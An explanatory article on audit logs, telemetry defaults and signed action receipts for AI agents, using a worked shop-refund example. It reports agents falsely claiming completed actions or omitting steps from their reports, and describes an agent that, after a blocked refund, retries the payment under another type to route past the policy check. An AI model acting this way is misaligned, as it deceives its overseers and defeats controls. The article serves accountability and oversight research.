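# Audit logs and receipts for the actions of AI agents

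## What is an audit log of an AI agent, and who writes it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can look up records, send messages or pay bills on other systems. This software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the operations the model requests and returns the results. Each request is a tool call. An action is an operation that would have an effect outside the model or disclose something, even if it fails or a check blocks it.

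An audit log is a chronological record that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later establish what happened and under whose authority. The idea is much older than AI agents. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* both as a chronological record of system activities and as "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". Its entry for *audit trail* also requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation from its start to its result. Agents make this requirement hard to meet, because a single request can pass through software belonging to several organisations, each of which can record only its own part.

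### A refund from start to finish

A customer tells an online shop's support chat that her $40 lamp arrived broken and she wants a refund. The shop uses an agent for such requests. The agent's harness sends the model her message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and the model responds with a tool call to read the order file. The file contains the price and a free-text note with no author: "Spoke to customer, agreed to pay back 400."

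The model then issues a tool call for a refund of 400 dollars. Before the call reaches any payment software, it passes through an enforcement point, a component that allows, blocks or holds each tool call. The shop's rule lets the agent refund no more than the price of an order, so the enforcement point blocks the call and returns a refusal. The model then issues a call for a goodwill payment of 400 dollars, with the note as the reason. Goodwill payments need a person's approval, so the enforcement point holds the call and shows the amount and the reason on a supervisor's screen. The screen does not show the earlier refusal, and the supervisor approves the payment. The call then goes to the tool server, the program that offers the shop's payment functions to the agent, which passes it to a payment company. The company pays out 400 dollars, and the agent writes to the customer that her refund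 has gone through.

Strictly speaking, the money left as a separate payout, not a refund. Payment companies cap refunds. Under the rules in Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a shop cannot refund more in total than the original charge. An accountant who searches the payment company's refunds for the sum in the agent's message will therefore not find it.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the content, and a human approves the second attempt. Nian, Yuan and colleagues point out that an auditor who has only the successful action cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got around the policy. In the shop's case, the payment looks the same whether the supervisor knew about the promise of 400 dollars or trusted a typing error for 40.

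### Who can record what

In this example the shop runs the harness, the enforcement point and the tool server, while the model and the payment system belong to outside companies.

| Party | What reaches it | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat messages and the money | Her copy of the chat, a bank statement | Everything between her request and the reply |
| Harness | All input to the model, all output, every tool result | The full transcript | What happens inside the payment company |
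| Model provider | The input that the harness sends, and the model's output | Both, with times | Whether anyone carried out a tool call, except through what the harness sends back |
| Enforcement point | Each tool call and the account behind it | Amount, rule, decision, time, approver | The chat and, usually, the order note |
| Supervisor | The amount and the stated reason | The approval | The refused attempt |
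| Tool server | Calls that the enforcement point lets through | Each call and its result | The refused attempt and the chat |
| Payment system | An instruction to pay | Amount, recipient, time, status | That an agent asked, and what it had read |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used set of rules for connecting agents to tools, keeps the full conversation in the host application (here, the harness) and gives each tool server only the context it needs. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means nobody can tell from a tool server's log alone why the agent made a call.

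The enforcement point is the natural place to record permission, because every call has to pass it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version, which intercepts an agent's traffic at a gateway and checks each request against fixed rules before the agent can use a tool. In AWS's example, the gateway receives the tool call and a token that identifies the caller as "refund-agent" and lists what that account may do. The gateway can therefore record which account asked for what, but the call and token contain nothing about the lamp or the note. Aegis, a similar component that some of the *Auditable Agents* team built, stores the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, the time and the decision for each call it intercepts, and it treats "pending" as a separate state from "allow" and "block". An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy layer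 should make and record the authorisation decision, rather than leaving it to the model's own reasoning.

The refused call appears in few places. It never reached the tool server or the payment company, so each of their logs contains only one ordinary, successful payment.

### The agent's account is a claim

When a model writes "your refund has gone through", the sentence may well be true, but models also write it when nothing has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which a program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed to have completed an action in roughly 45 to 48 percent of failed runs. One airline agent said it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

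Those percentages are shares of failures, and false claims of success make up about 6 percent of all runs. The share of failures varied widely by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and newer models have since come out. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, the share was 3 percent. Advani treats the link between independent checking and the lower share only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 cases.

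Evidence from real use is similar. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work behind them, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. The standard is strict, since one such claim in a long report is enough and an unsupported claim may be true, but an auditor would apply the same one.

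An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported the fault resolved, each time after checking with a test write that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault came back.

Reports also leave things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of their tool calls in several thousand real coding sessions, and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. This figure understates how much the reports cover, because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I read the configuration files" counts once however many files the agent opened. Even so, omission is the more serious problem in the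 shop's case, because an agent could report the 400-dollar payment and leave out the refusal without saying anything false.

Advani tested whether a second model could catch the false claims by reading the transcript, using five models as judges with several sets of instructions. On the customer-service runs, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because the judges treated confident closing language as a sign of success.

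The payment company creates its own record in the course of moving the money, and neither the model nor the shop writes it. The record is evidence of an effect, but it needs careful reading. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists a field for why a refund is still pending, and "insufficient_funds" is one of the possible values, so a refund can exist in the system before any money has arrived. If the shop's software copies the agent's stated reason into the payment's description, that reason is still the agent's claim, even though the payment company now stores it.

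The same caution applies inside a transcript. The harness records tool calls and results as they occur, but the model writes the explanations around them.

### Chat histories, traces and monitoring

The shop probably has several records already. Its chat history holds the messages between the customer and the agent, here the request and the good news. It doesn't include the refusal or the approval.

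Its engineers may also keep traces. A trace is the record of one request through a system, divided into timed steps called spans, and engineers use it to find out why something was slow or broke. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists what harnesses typically log: model calls, tool calls, reads and writes of the agent's memory, decision branches, and totals such as error rates and the amount of text processed. A good trace of the refund could therefore contain nearly everything an auditor wants, but it usually lacks protection against tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, compared descriptions of several tracing systems and found no mention of signatures or any other way to detect tampering. Such a trace is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it, which is acceptable to an engineer debugging their own system but less so to a customer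 in dispute with the shop.

Live monitoring lets someone step in while the agent is running. A monitor might raise an alarm at any payment of ten times the order's value, and it can do this while discarding every event that raised no alarm.

An audit log may draw on the same events as all of these, but it is written for someone outside the team who may read it months later, may have opposing interests, and cannot ask the engineers to fill the gaps from memory. The log therefore has to include refusals and approvals as well as successes, and its keeper has to be able to show that nobody has altered it.

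### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, assign responsibility. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. At the shop, auditing begins when the accountant asks about the 400 dollars. Whether it can succeed depends on whether the engineers had earlier chosen to have the enforcement point store its refusals.

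Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They say that blocking bad actions is not enough, because a blocked action still needs an explanation and a human override still needs a recorded origin. The refund supports them, since the check worked as designed and the money still went out. They report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond. They concede that their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

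A log alone does not create accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats records as support for identifiable actors, a way to question them, and the possibility of consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which ties the event to a procedure that can question the action and change its consequences. If the shop had wrongly refused the customer her 40 dollars, a flawless log would help her only if somebody with the power to pay her had to read it.

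### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data of any size. If someone changes "40" to "400" in a record, the record's digest changes too, so anyone who kept the original digest can detect the edit.

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a record with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The shop could sign the agent's mistaken message and the signature would still be valid, so a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true.

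### What an investigator asks

Nian and colleagues reduce an audit to five questions, and the refund shows that the answers can be spread across different systems. One question is what happened, and the payment company can establish that 400 dollars left the shop's account. Another is the context in which it happened. Answering that requires the harness's transcript, which places the note before the first attempt and the refusal before the second, and the order system's records, if they show who wrote the note.

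The enforcement point's log can show whether the action was allowed, provided that it includes the version of the rule in force that day and the supervisor's approval. If either is missing, nobody can tell.

It is harder to say who was responsible. The candidates include whoever wrote the note, the supervisor who approved the payment without being shown the refusal, whoever designed the approval screen, and whoever wrote a rule that capped refunds but left goodwill payments to a person's judgement. A log can show who filled each of these roles, but people have to decide how to divide the blame.

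The recorded amount can be trusted because an outside company holds its own copy. The record of the refusal is less trustworthy because the shop wrote it, stores it, and might prefer that it did not exist. The only copy outside the shop's control is whatever the model provider has kept of the harness's refusal message to the model.

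## What do agent systems record today, and for how long?

Current agent software can record most of what happened in the refund example, but its default settings often leave out details an auditor would need, such as the amount in a tool call. Developers omit these details because prompts and tool arguments can contain card numbers, passwords or medical details, and because storing every prompt and argument is expensive.

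### OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to send traces, measurements and log events to whatever storage system their operator chooses. Its semantic conventions are agreed field names, which let software from different companies use the same label for, say, the model that answered a request. Its conventions for generative AI and agents are unfinished. The project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. Its status was "Development", so names and structures may change. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, judged in May that the core concepts had settled, although the project had published no timetable for a stable version.

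Software written for an older version should keep using the old field names until its operator opts in to the new ones, so two of the shop's suppliers could both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different field names for the same fact.

The conventions define a type of span for each kind of step. In the refund, one "invoke_agent" span could cover the agent's whole handling of the customer's message. It would contain a "chat" span for each request to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what an "invoke_agent" span can record, including the agent's identifier and version, the conversation's identifier, the model the software requested and the model that responded. The two models can differ. In the examples given, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding one is "gpt-4-0613". The provider's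 name is less reliable, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software may not be able to identify which company operates the address it sends them to.

Tool calls are recorded in less detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so the software records them only if the operator asks. With these defaults, a trace of the refund would show that the agent used a payment tool, but not that it tried to pay 400 dollars. In April 2026, the lists of fields for agent and tool spans also had none for the end user or for a person who approved a call.

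The same default applies to everything the model reads and writes. An operator who wants the text can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and leave a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for busy or sensitive production systems, but in April its conventions still had only a to-do note for a common way to write the reference. The software that uploads the text may modify it first, which lets an operator remove card numbers but means the stored version may differ from what the model read.

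Tracing can also leave gaps that matter more to auditors than to engineers. Tracing systems may keep only a sample of requests, which might not include the particular payment an accountant needs to check. And a span exists only where a developer has added the code that writes it. Applications often run tools directly, and automatic recording can miss these calls, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for them by hand. Wang makes a similar point about gateways, which can record the traffic that passes through them but not an agent's use of local tools. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol, with spans for both the client and the server, but a tool server can follow the protocol without writing any spans.

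### Transcripts on the programmer's computer

Coding agents keep much fuller records. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and both save a transcript of each session there.

A Codex transcript records every prompt, model response, tool call and approval decision with a timestamp, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (2026). Vaughan says most developers ignore these files until something goes wrong. Claude Code's transcripts similarly include anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text, according to Anthropic's documentation.

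The transcript is the best single source for reconstructing a session, but it is also a security risk. Claude Code stores it as unencrypted text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the transcript will contain those passwords. The person who ran the agent can delete the transcript, so a missing one may prove little, and a surviving one is weak evidence in that person's favour.

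An auditor may have trouble reading Claude Code transcripts with standard software, because Anthropic treats the format of their entries as internal and changes it between versions. Anthropic warns that a program that matches transcripts with other records can break with any release.

### Records exported to the company

An employer can't easily collect transcripts from hundreds of laptops. Both products can instead send events to the employer's own storage through OpenTelemetry, but somebody has to switch this on. The two companies mostly use their own event names rather than OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for agents.

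Claude Code's event logs omit the text of prompts, the arguments of tool calls and the content that tools return unless the operator turns on a separate setting for each. By default, the event for a completed tool call contains the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its arguments in bytes. The event for a payment would therefore not show the amount, and the recorded sizes for payments of $40 and $400 would differ by only one byte.

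Even with the settings turned on, the record is incomplete. Claude Code cuts off each argument after 512 characters, so a long email that an agent sent through a tool would be incomplete in the employer's records. In traces, it includes a tool's output only when the call succeeds. The error message from a failed call goes into a different event, again only if the operator has asked for details. The event for the model's reply contains the visible text but not the chain of thought.

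When a user or a rule rejects a tool call, Claude Code records the rejection in a separate decision event. It writes no result event because the tool never ran, so an analyst who searches only result events will miss the refusal. For calls that did run, the result event also records where the permission came from, such as a standing setting, a user, or a hook (a script that the operator attaches to the harness).

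According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* as of May 2026, Codex can also export a record of events, but export is off by default. When it is on, Codex records the length of each prompt but not its text. It also records whether each tool call was approved or denied, and whether a user or a setting decided. For calls that ran, it records the duration, whether the call succeeded, and a snippet of the output. OpenAI calls its list of events representative, so Codex may record more. Separately, Codex sends OpenAI anonymous usage data by default, which includes the kind of tool that ran but not the command.

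Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, can export events that show whether a user approved or rejected each action or whether it went ahead under an existing permission. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the export is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, and an administrator has to set it up.

When an agent works under a shared account, even a detailed record may not show who made a request. Claude Tag, for example, lets people call on Claude in a shared chat channel, where it works under the organisation's identity rather than an individual employee's. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the exported user fields to identify who made the request. The channel's own history may show who it was, if the company has kept it.

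These records can have gaps even when the agent was active. If the script that supplies Claude Code's login details for the storage system fails, the storage system receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Event numbers restart whenever the program starts, so in a session that someone closed and later resumed, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one, or the same number. Repeated numbers can therefore appear without any tampering. Anthropic advises sorting events by time first.

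### The refund in four records

The table compares what each system's records would contain if the shop ran its refund agent on that system with export switched on and every other setting at its default. In this example, the enforcement point works through the harness's own permission checks, so the harness receives every decision.

| Fact | OpenTelemetry agent and tool spans | Claude Code's exported events | Codex's exported events | Codex transcript |
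|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 dollars | No | No, only the size of the arguments | Arguments not listed; the output snippet might include it | Yes, in the tool call |
| The refused first attempt | No field for a refusal | Yes, in a decision event | Yes, in a decision event | Yes |
| The approval | No field for an approver | The source of the permission | Whether a user or a setting approved | Yes |
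| The person behind a shared account | No field for the end user | No, only the shared identity | Not listed | Vaughan lists no such field |
| The model version | Requested and responding model | Model identifier | Model name | Vaughan lists no such field |

The shop's actual arrangement would leave less of a record. Its enforcement point is separate from the harness, so the harness would receive the refusal as text returned by a tool call, which the export would omit by default. The only trace of the supervisor's approval would be a goodwill payment that took unusually long.

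OpenTelemetry's lists have no field for what the supervisor saw on an approval screen, so a trace containing only the listed fields could not show that the supervisor never learned of the refusal.

### How long the records last

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. If the shop's accountant asked about the payment after six weeks, the fullest record of it would be gone. The agent's temporary folder, which can hold drafts and helper scripts, is deleted at the same time as the transcript, or earlier if the operating system clears it.

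The user can change how long Claude Code keeps transcripts, with a minimum of one day, or stop it from writing them. An employer can set the period centrally, which overrides the user's choice. Anthropic recommends a shorter period as one way to limit the damage from passwords in transcripts. This is sensible for security, but it leaves an auditor less time to retrieve the transcripts.

Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has kept a transcript indefinitely if the user started or last continued the session in the desktop app or in Cowork, unless someone sets an age limit for those sessions too. An employer's central setting, or the configuration for US health-privacy rules, returns them to the ordinary period. In a company that has configured none of this, a year-old transcript from the desktop app might therefore still exist when a two-month-old one from the command line has been deleted.

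Codex seems to keep its files longer. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a background program that compresses older transcripts, and it presents deletion as something the user does by hand. This suggests that transcripts stay until somebody deletes them, but the guide is not OpenAI's own documentation.

The company that receives exported records decides how long to keep them, unless a law or contract sets a minimum. OpenTelemetry standardises the form of a record but, as Wang explains, leaves the operator to decide how long to keep it, where to store it and who can access it. He advises companies to write down rules for all three before they start capturing content. The shop would therefore decide how long to keep records that a customer might later want to use as evidence against it.

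### What researchers have measured

Research supports the impression that agent records are designed for debugging. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that OpenTelemetry spans, the dashboards of tracing products such as LangSmith and Langfuse, and the logs that agent-building kits produce all assume that a single party writes the records, reads them and can change them. The researchers built an alternative, so they have an interest in the comparison, but Claude Code's transcripts, as documented, fit their description.

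An earlier survey by Dong and colleagues, *AgentOps* (2024), covered 17 observability tools and proposed a common set of span types for agents. Nian and colleagues note that the survey offers no way to assign responsibility or detect changes to a record, and that Dong's group acknowledges it may have missed links between steps. Several of the products described above have appeared since the survey was published.

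Nian and colleagues also compared 11 earlier pieces of work on agent safety and accountability against their five audit questions, and none covered all five. The most common gaps were protection against tampering and coverage of the whole course of a task, including retries and approvals. Two of the systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, check an agent's actions as it runs but keep its history only in memory, so they leave no lasting record for an auditor. The comparison is limited as evidence about practice because it rates what research papers specify, not what companies have installed, and because the raters also wrote the criteria.

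A program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running them. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them (44 percent) as critical. About 64 percent of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues say these security problems are not direct measurements of auditability. They argue that auditability depends on security, because an auditor can't fully trust the record of what a tool did if the tool accepts unchecked input. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of such flaws in a project whether it keeps good logs, or any logs at all. The scan placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier. Some of the six, such as Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, are research projects, and we may learn little from them about the software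 a shop would use to pay refunds.

A more direct test would compare what an agent did with what its logs contain. Nian and colleagues define two measures for this: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary details that survive for each recorded action. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings could score well on the first and badly on the second, because it can list every tool call without the arguments. An auditor could not then use the trace to check the shop's rule against refunding more than the price of an order. Nian and colleagues applied neither measure to the six projects.

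## What should a receipt for one action contain?

A receipt is a self-contained record of one action that someone outside the organisation can check. With a good receipt for the 400-dollar payment, the shop's accountant would not have to piece together what happened from the chat history, the enforcement point's log and the payment company's records.

The table lists what that receipt would contain. Its last column shows where each fact would go in the much smaller format that Sahu proposes in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (2026). The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is not a standard, and it expires after six months.

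| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the 400 dollars | Place in Sahu's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | Which action is this? | A unique number, plus the number of the refused attempt | step_id, with no link to the attempt |
| Kind of action | What did the agent ask for? | A goodwill payment | action_id |
| Arguments | With what values? | 400 dollars, the customer's account, the order number, the stated reason | params |
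| Agent and model version | Which software produced the call? | Versions of the harness, the shop's instructions and the model | actor, which holds the agent's name only |
| Principal and delegation | On whose authority? | The shop, through its support agent and tool server | actor, which holds one user's name |
| Policy version and decision | Which rule applied, and with what result? | The goodwill rule in force that day; held for approval | No field |
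| Approval | Who agreed, and to what? | The supervisor, the time, a copy of the screen | No field |
| Inputs relied on | What led to the call? | The customer's message, the order file with its note, the refusal | No field |
| Outcome | What happened? | Paid, with the payment company's reference number | success, which is true or false |
| Time | When? | Times of the call, the approval and the payment | ts_ms, a single time |

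The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, here the shop. The delegation chain runs from the principal through the agent and its tools to the system that carried out the action.

### Fields that are easy to get wrong

The kind of action should be the operation that actually ran, here a goodwill payment and not the refund in the agent's message.

The receipt should record any change made to the arguments before they reach the payment software. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for enforcement points, lets them modify a call as well as allow, refuse or delay it. If the shop's enforcement point had cut the payment to 40 dollars, the receipt would need both the original amount and the reduced one.

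The receipt needs the versions of the model, the harness and the shop's instructions, because an update to any of them can change how the agent responds to the same message. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, requires the version of the agent's software in every record but makes the model's identifier optional.

A receipt must record the policy and the delegation chain as they stood when the agent acted. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, copies both the policy and the action from the record of the decision and never reconstructs them from the current policy file. Otherwise, if the shop tightened its goodwill rule after the mistake, the supervisor could appear to have broken a rule that did not yet exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends recording the delegation chain as it stood at the time of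 the call, not just the final credential that the agent presented.

When a person approves an action, the receipt should record what they were shown as well as who they are. Under AARM, the receipt records the approver's identity, the decision and the time, which would make the supervisor look fully responsible for the 400 dollars. Sharif's draft is closer to what the shop needs because it includes an optional digest of the context the approver received. A digest of the approval screen and a stored copy would show that the screen left out the earlier refusal.

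Each approval must also apply to only one payment. When an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, the system can act on the same approval several times, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). To prevent this, the system that issued the approvals had to keep a lasting count of how often each had been used. A receipt with the approval's identifier and that count would let an accountant check whether an approval had been used for one payment or three.

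The hardest field to record is the inputs. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that a record should preserve what the system believed or relied on when it decided, because without this a later replay gives little more than a history of statuses. The shop's payment, for example, makes no sense without the note about 400. But nobody can directly observe which inputs a model relied on. The harness can record only what it sent to the model, and an accurate receipt would label the field that way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the links between inputs and later actions as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale.

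### What the smaller receipt leaves out

The table omits three of the nine fields in Sahu's format. The prev_hash field ties a receipt to the one before it, and the public_key and signature fields let a reader check who signed the receipt. The format is deliberately small so that an auditor can check receipts without a network connection or help from the company that produced them.

The params field accepts any structured data, so the shop could put the policy version, the approver and the inputs there. Similarly, in Sahu's examples, one receipt records that a rule requires approval before an agent publishes a software package, and a second, 12 seconds later, records that a user called Alice approved it. However, the draft does not specify names for these details, so another company could use different ones, and auditors would have to adapt their software to each company's names.

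The success field can be ambiguous. Both of Sahu's example receipts set it to true, but this means only that the check and the approval took place. Neither receipt records that the package was published. For the shop's first attempt, "false" could mean that a rule blocked the refund or that the payment company's system was down. Sharif's draft avoids this ambiguity with five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. Timeout should have its own value because a payment may have gone through even if the reply never arrived.

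AARM's list of mandatory contents is useful for checking the table. It contains most of the same items, and its additions include a signature and, for a payment that waited for a supervisor, the reason for the delay and how it ended. It does not mention the version of the agent or the model.

### When a record is good enough

Nian and colleagues combine the answers to an auditor's five questions into a single verdict:

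V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν (nu) is the finding on whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ (sigma) is the protection on the record. Each part depends on a different property of the system, and these properties are their five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Part of V | In the refund | How Nian and colleagues measure it |
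|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | A goodwill payment of 400 dollars | Share of actions logged; share of necessary details kept |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | A refusal, a second attempt, a wait, an approval | Share of phases observed; amount of activity missed |
| Policy checkability | ν | Complied, since a supervisor approved it | Share of rules an auditor can decide; delay in finding a violation |
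| Responsibility attribution | r | Payment company, tool server, agent, shop | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length recovered |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Whatever protection the shop's log has | Level of protection; time needed to verify it |

From weakest to strongest, the levels of protection are none, a log that only accepts additions, a log with linked digests, and a signed log. Without protection for the record, the other four parts of the verdict are doubtful too. The refund also shows a limit of the scheme, because the payment followed the goodwill rule even though the shop would never knowingly have made it.

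The two measures of action recoverability are simple to calculate. Suppose the agent takes ten relevant actions during a longer complaint and the log contains eight of them. The share logged, which Nian and colleagues call the action coverage rate (ACR), is

ACR = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Record fidelity (RF) averages the share of details kept over those eight actions. Say that each action needs four details: the tool, the arguments, the result and the time. Six of the eight records have all four, and the other two have only the tool and the time, so those two score 0.5 each:

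RF = (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.875

Record fidelity does not count the two missing actions. If someone deleted the two thin records, fidelity would rise to 1 while coverage fell to 0.6, so a company that published only its fidelity figure could improve it by logging less. Both measures also give a 400-dollar payment the same weight as reading the order file.

To calculate coverage, an auditor has to know that there were ten actions, which can't be learned from a log with eight entries. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes checking that every change that occurred matches a record of an approved and executed action, and that every such record matches a change. The shop could do this with the payment company's list. A payment without a receipt would suggest that something had bypassed the enforcement point, and a receipt for a payment that the company never made would be false or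 mistaken. The comparison can't show that a refusal is missing from the log, though, because a refusal changes nothing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their measure of context. If a log doesn't contain an approval, that may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

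### Why one missing field matters

Suppose the shop starts requiring approval for refunds above 100 dollars. To check whether an action complied, an auditor needs to know the kind of action, the amount and any approval. Nian and colleagues allow three results for such a check: the record shows compliance, it shows a violation, or the question is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that if a rule requires a certain field, and none of the records that could help decide the rule contains it, the result is undecidable. This follows because deciding the rule requires every necessary field to appear somewhere in those records. They say this is not a deep result, but it matters a lot in practice. For checking a rule that depends on refund amounts, a log of a million refunds without amounts is no better than a log of ten.

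The proposition is slightly too strict for the shop's rule. A refund with a recorded approval complies whatever its amount, so a missing amount matters only for refunds that nobody approved. The proposition also requires too little, because a log can contain every field and still not show whether a refund complied. If the amount and the approval are in separate records, an identifier has to connect them.

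A missing field can be filled in later only if the information left a trace elsewhere. The shop could recover lost amounts from the payment company, but no outside company holds the supervisor's approvals. The proposition also covers only rules that a program can check, so it doesn't cover "Be generous to customers with broken lamps", however detailed the receipt is.

### Who should write it

An agent is a poor choice to write its own receipts. Sharif allows it at the lowest levels of trust but warns that an agent could omit or alter records of its actions. The harness is a better choice for recording the inputs, since it assembles everything the model reads, but in many systems an auditor also wants to check the harness's behaviour.

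Sahu has the enforcement point write the receipt, since it handles refusals as well as permitted calls. Sharif also prefers a separate component at higher levels of trust, arguing that it has no incentive to leave anything out. But the company running the component may have one. The shop controls both its agent and its enforcement point, and it might want to lose the record of a refusal in a dispute with a customer or a bank.

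*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiving service write and sign the receipt instead. In the refund example, the payment company would issue a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, digests of the input and output, a status and a time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. The shop could not change the amount later without detection, but the payment company could not supply a receipt for the first attempt because that attempt never reached it.

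*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes two signatures. The agent signs the receipt first, then the enforcement service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature, so a later change to either would be detectable. At the shop, however, software under the same management would produce both signatures, so they would give an outsider less assurance than two independent signatures would.

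The shop should have the enforcement point record the request and the decision, because only it has access to both. The payment company should confirm the result, because it has its own record of the result and no reason to protect the shop.

### One record before the action and one after

Dividing the work this way produces two records of the same action, which together are more informative than either alone. A record made after the payment shows that money moved, but as Sharif points out, it cannot prove that any check took place beforehand. Someone could have added the approval to the log later.

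A record made before the payment has the opposite weakness, because it cannot show that the payment happened. *Faramesh* (2026), a system for controlling agents, deliberately logs only authorisation decisions, not their effects. Every effect should then follow a logged decision, but an accountant with only this log could not tell whether the customer had received her 400 dollars.

An accountant who has both records and finds a permission without a result can suspect a crash, a timeout or a payment still in progress, and ask the payment company. A result without a permission suggests that the call bypassed the check. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft requires an earlier record for any action that moves money, and it recommends that the later record include the earlier one's identifier. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an experimental study, splits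 the sequence further, with separate records for the decision, the model's call, the sending of that call and the change of state. These records would show whether a payment failed because the model never issued the call or because the software never sent it.

The earlier record is useful as evidence only if it came first. *CATP* requires the system to save it before releasing the action, and to stop the action if saving fails. This would make the shop's refunds less reliable, since a full disk could halt all of them. A label marking the record as written first is weaker evidence. In Sharif's example, an entry marked as written before a tool call also contains the time the call took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance.

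Records need little storage. Sharif estimates that each one is at most about 2,000 bytes and that signing adds about two milliseconds. An agent that produced 10,000 records a day would use between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year.

### Readable content or digests

A receipt may go to auditors, insurers and courts and may last for years. Sahu therefore advises companies to record identifiers, digests, counts and decisions instead of messages, file contents or personal data. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) also prefers identifiers and digests to users' own words, so that staff can investigate an incident without reading sensitive prompts. Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log.

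An investigator can use a digest to confirm a text that somebody still has, but not to recover a text that has been lost. If the receipt contained only a digest of the note on the order file and the shop had since deleted the note, the accountant would know that some text had existed but would learn nothing about the 400. Digests can also make rules impossible to check. In Sharif's example of a 500-pound transfer, the payment record contains only a digest of its arguments. The amount happens to appear in the earlier authorisation record, in a field for the estimated cost of an action, but the recipient appears nowhere in readable form, so an auditor could not use that log to check a rule about approved recipients.

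A digest also may not hide data that is easy to guess. Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the original data, which is reasonable for a long, unpredictable message but wrong for an amount of money. There are only a million possible amounts up to $10,000 in whole cents, so anyone who knows the format can compute the digest of each and look for a match. At Sharif's estimate of a hundredth of a millisecond per digest, this takes about ten seconds. If the digest covers several arguments, the guesser must also know or guess the others, but an order number and a customer's name may not be secret.

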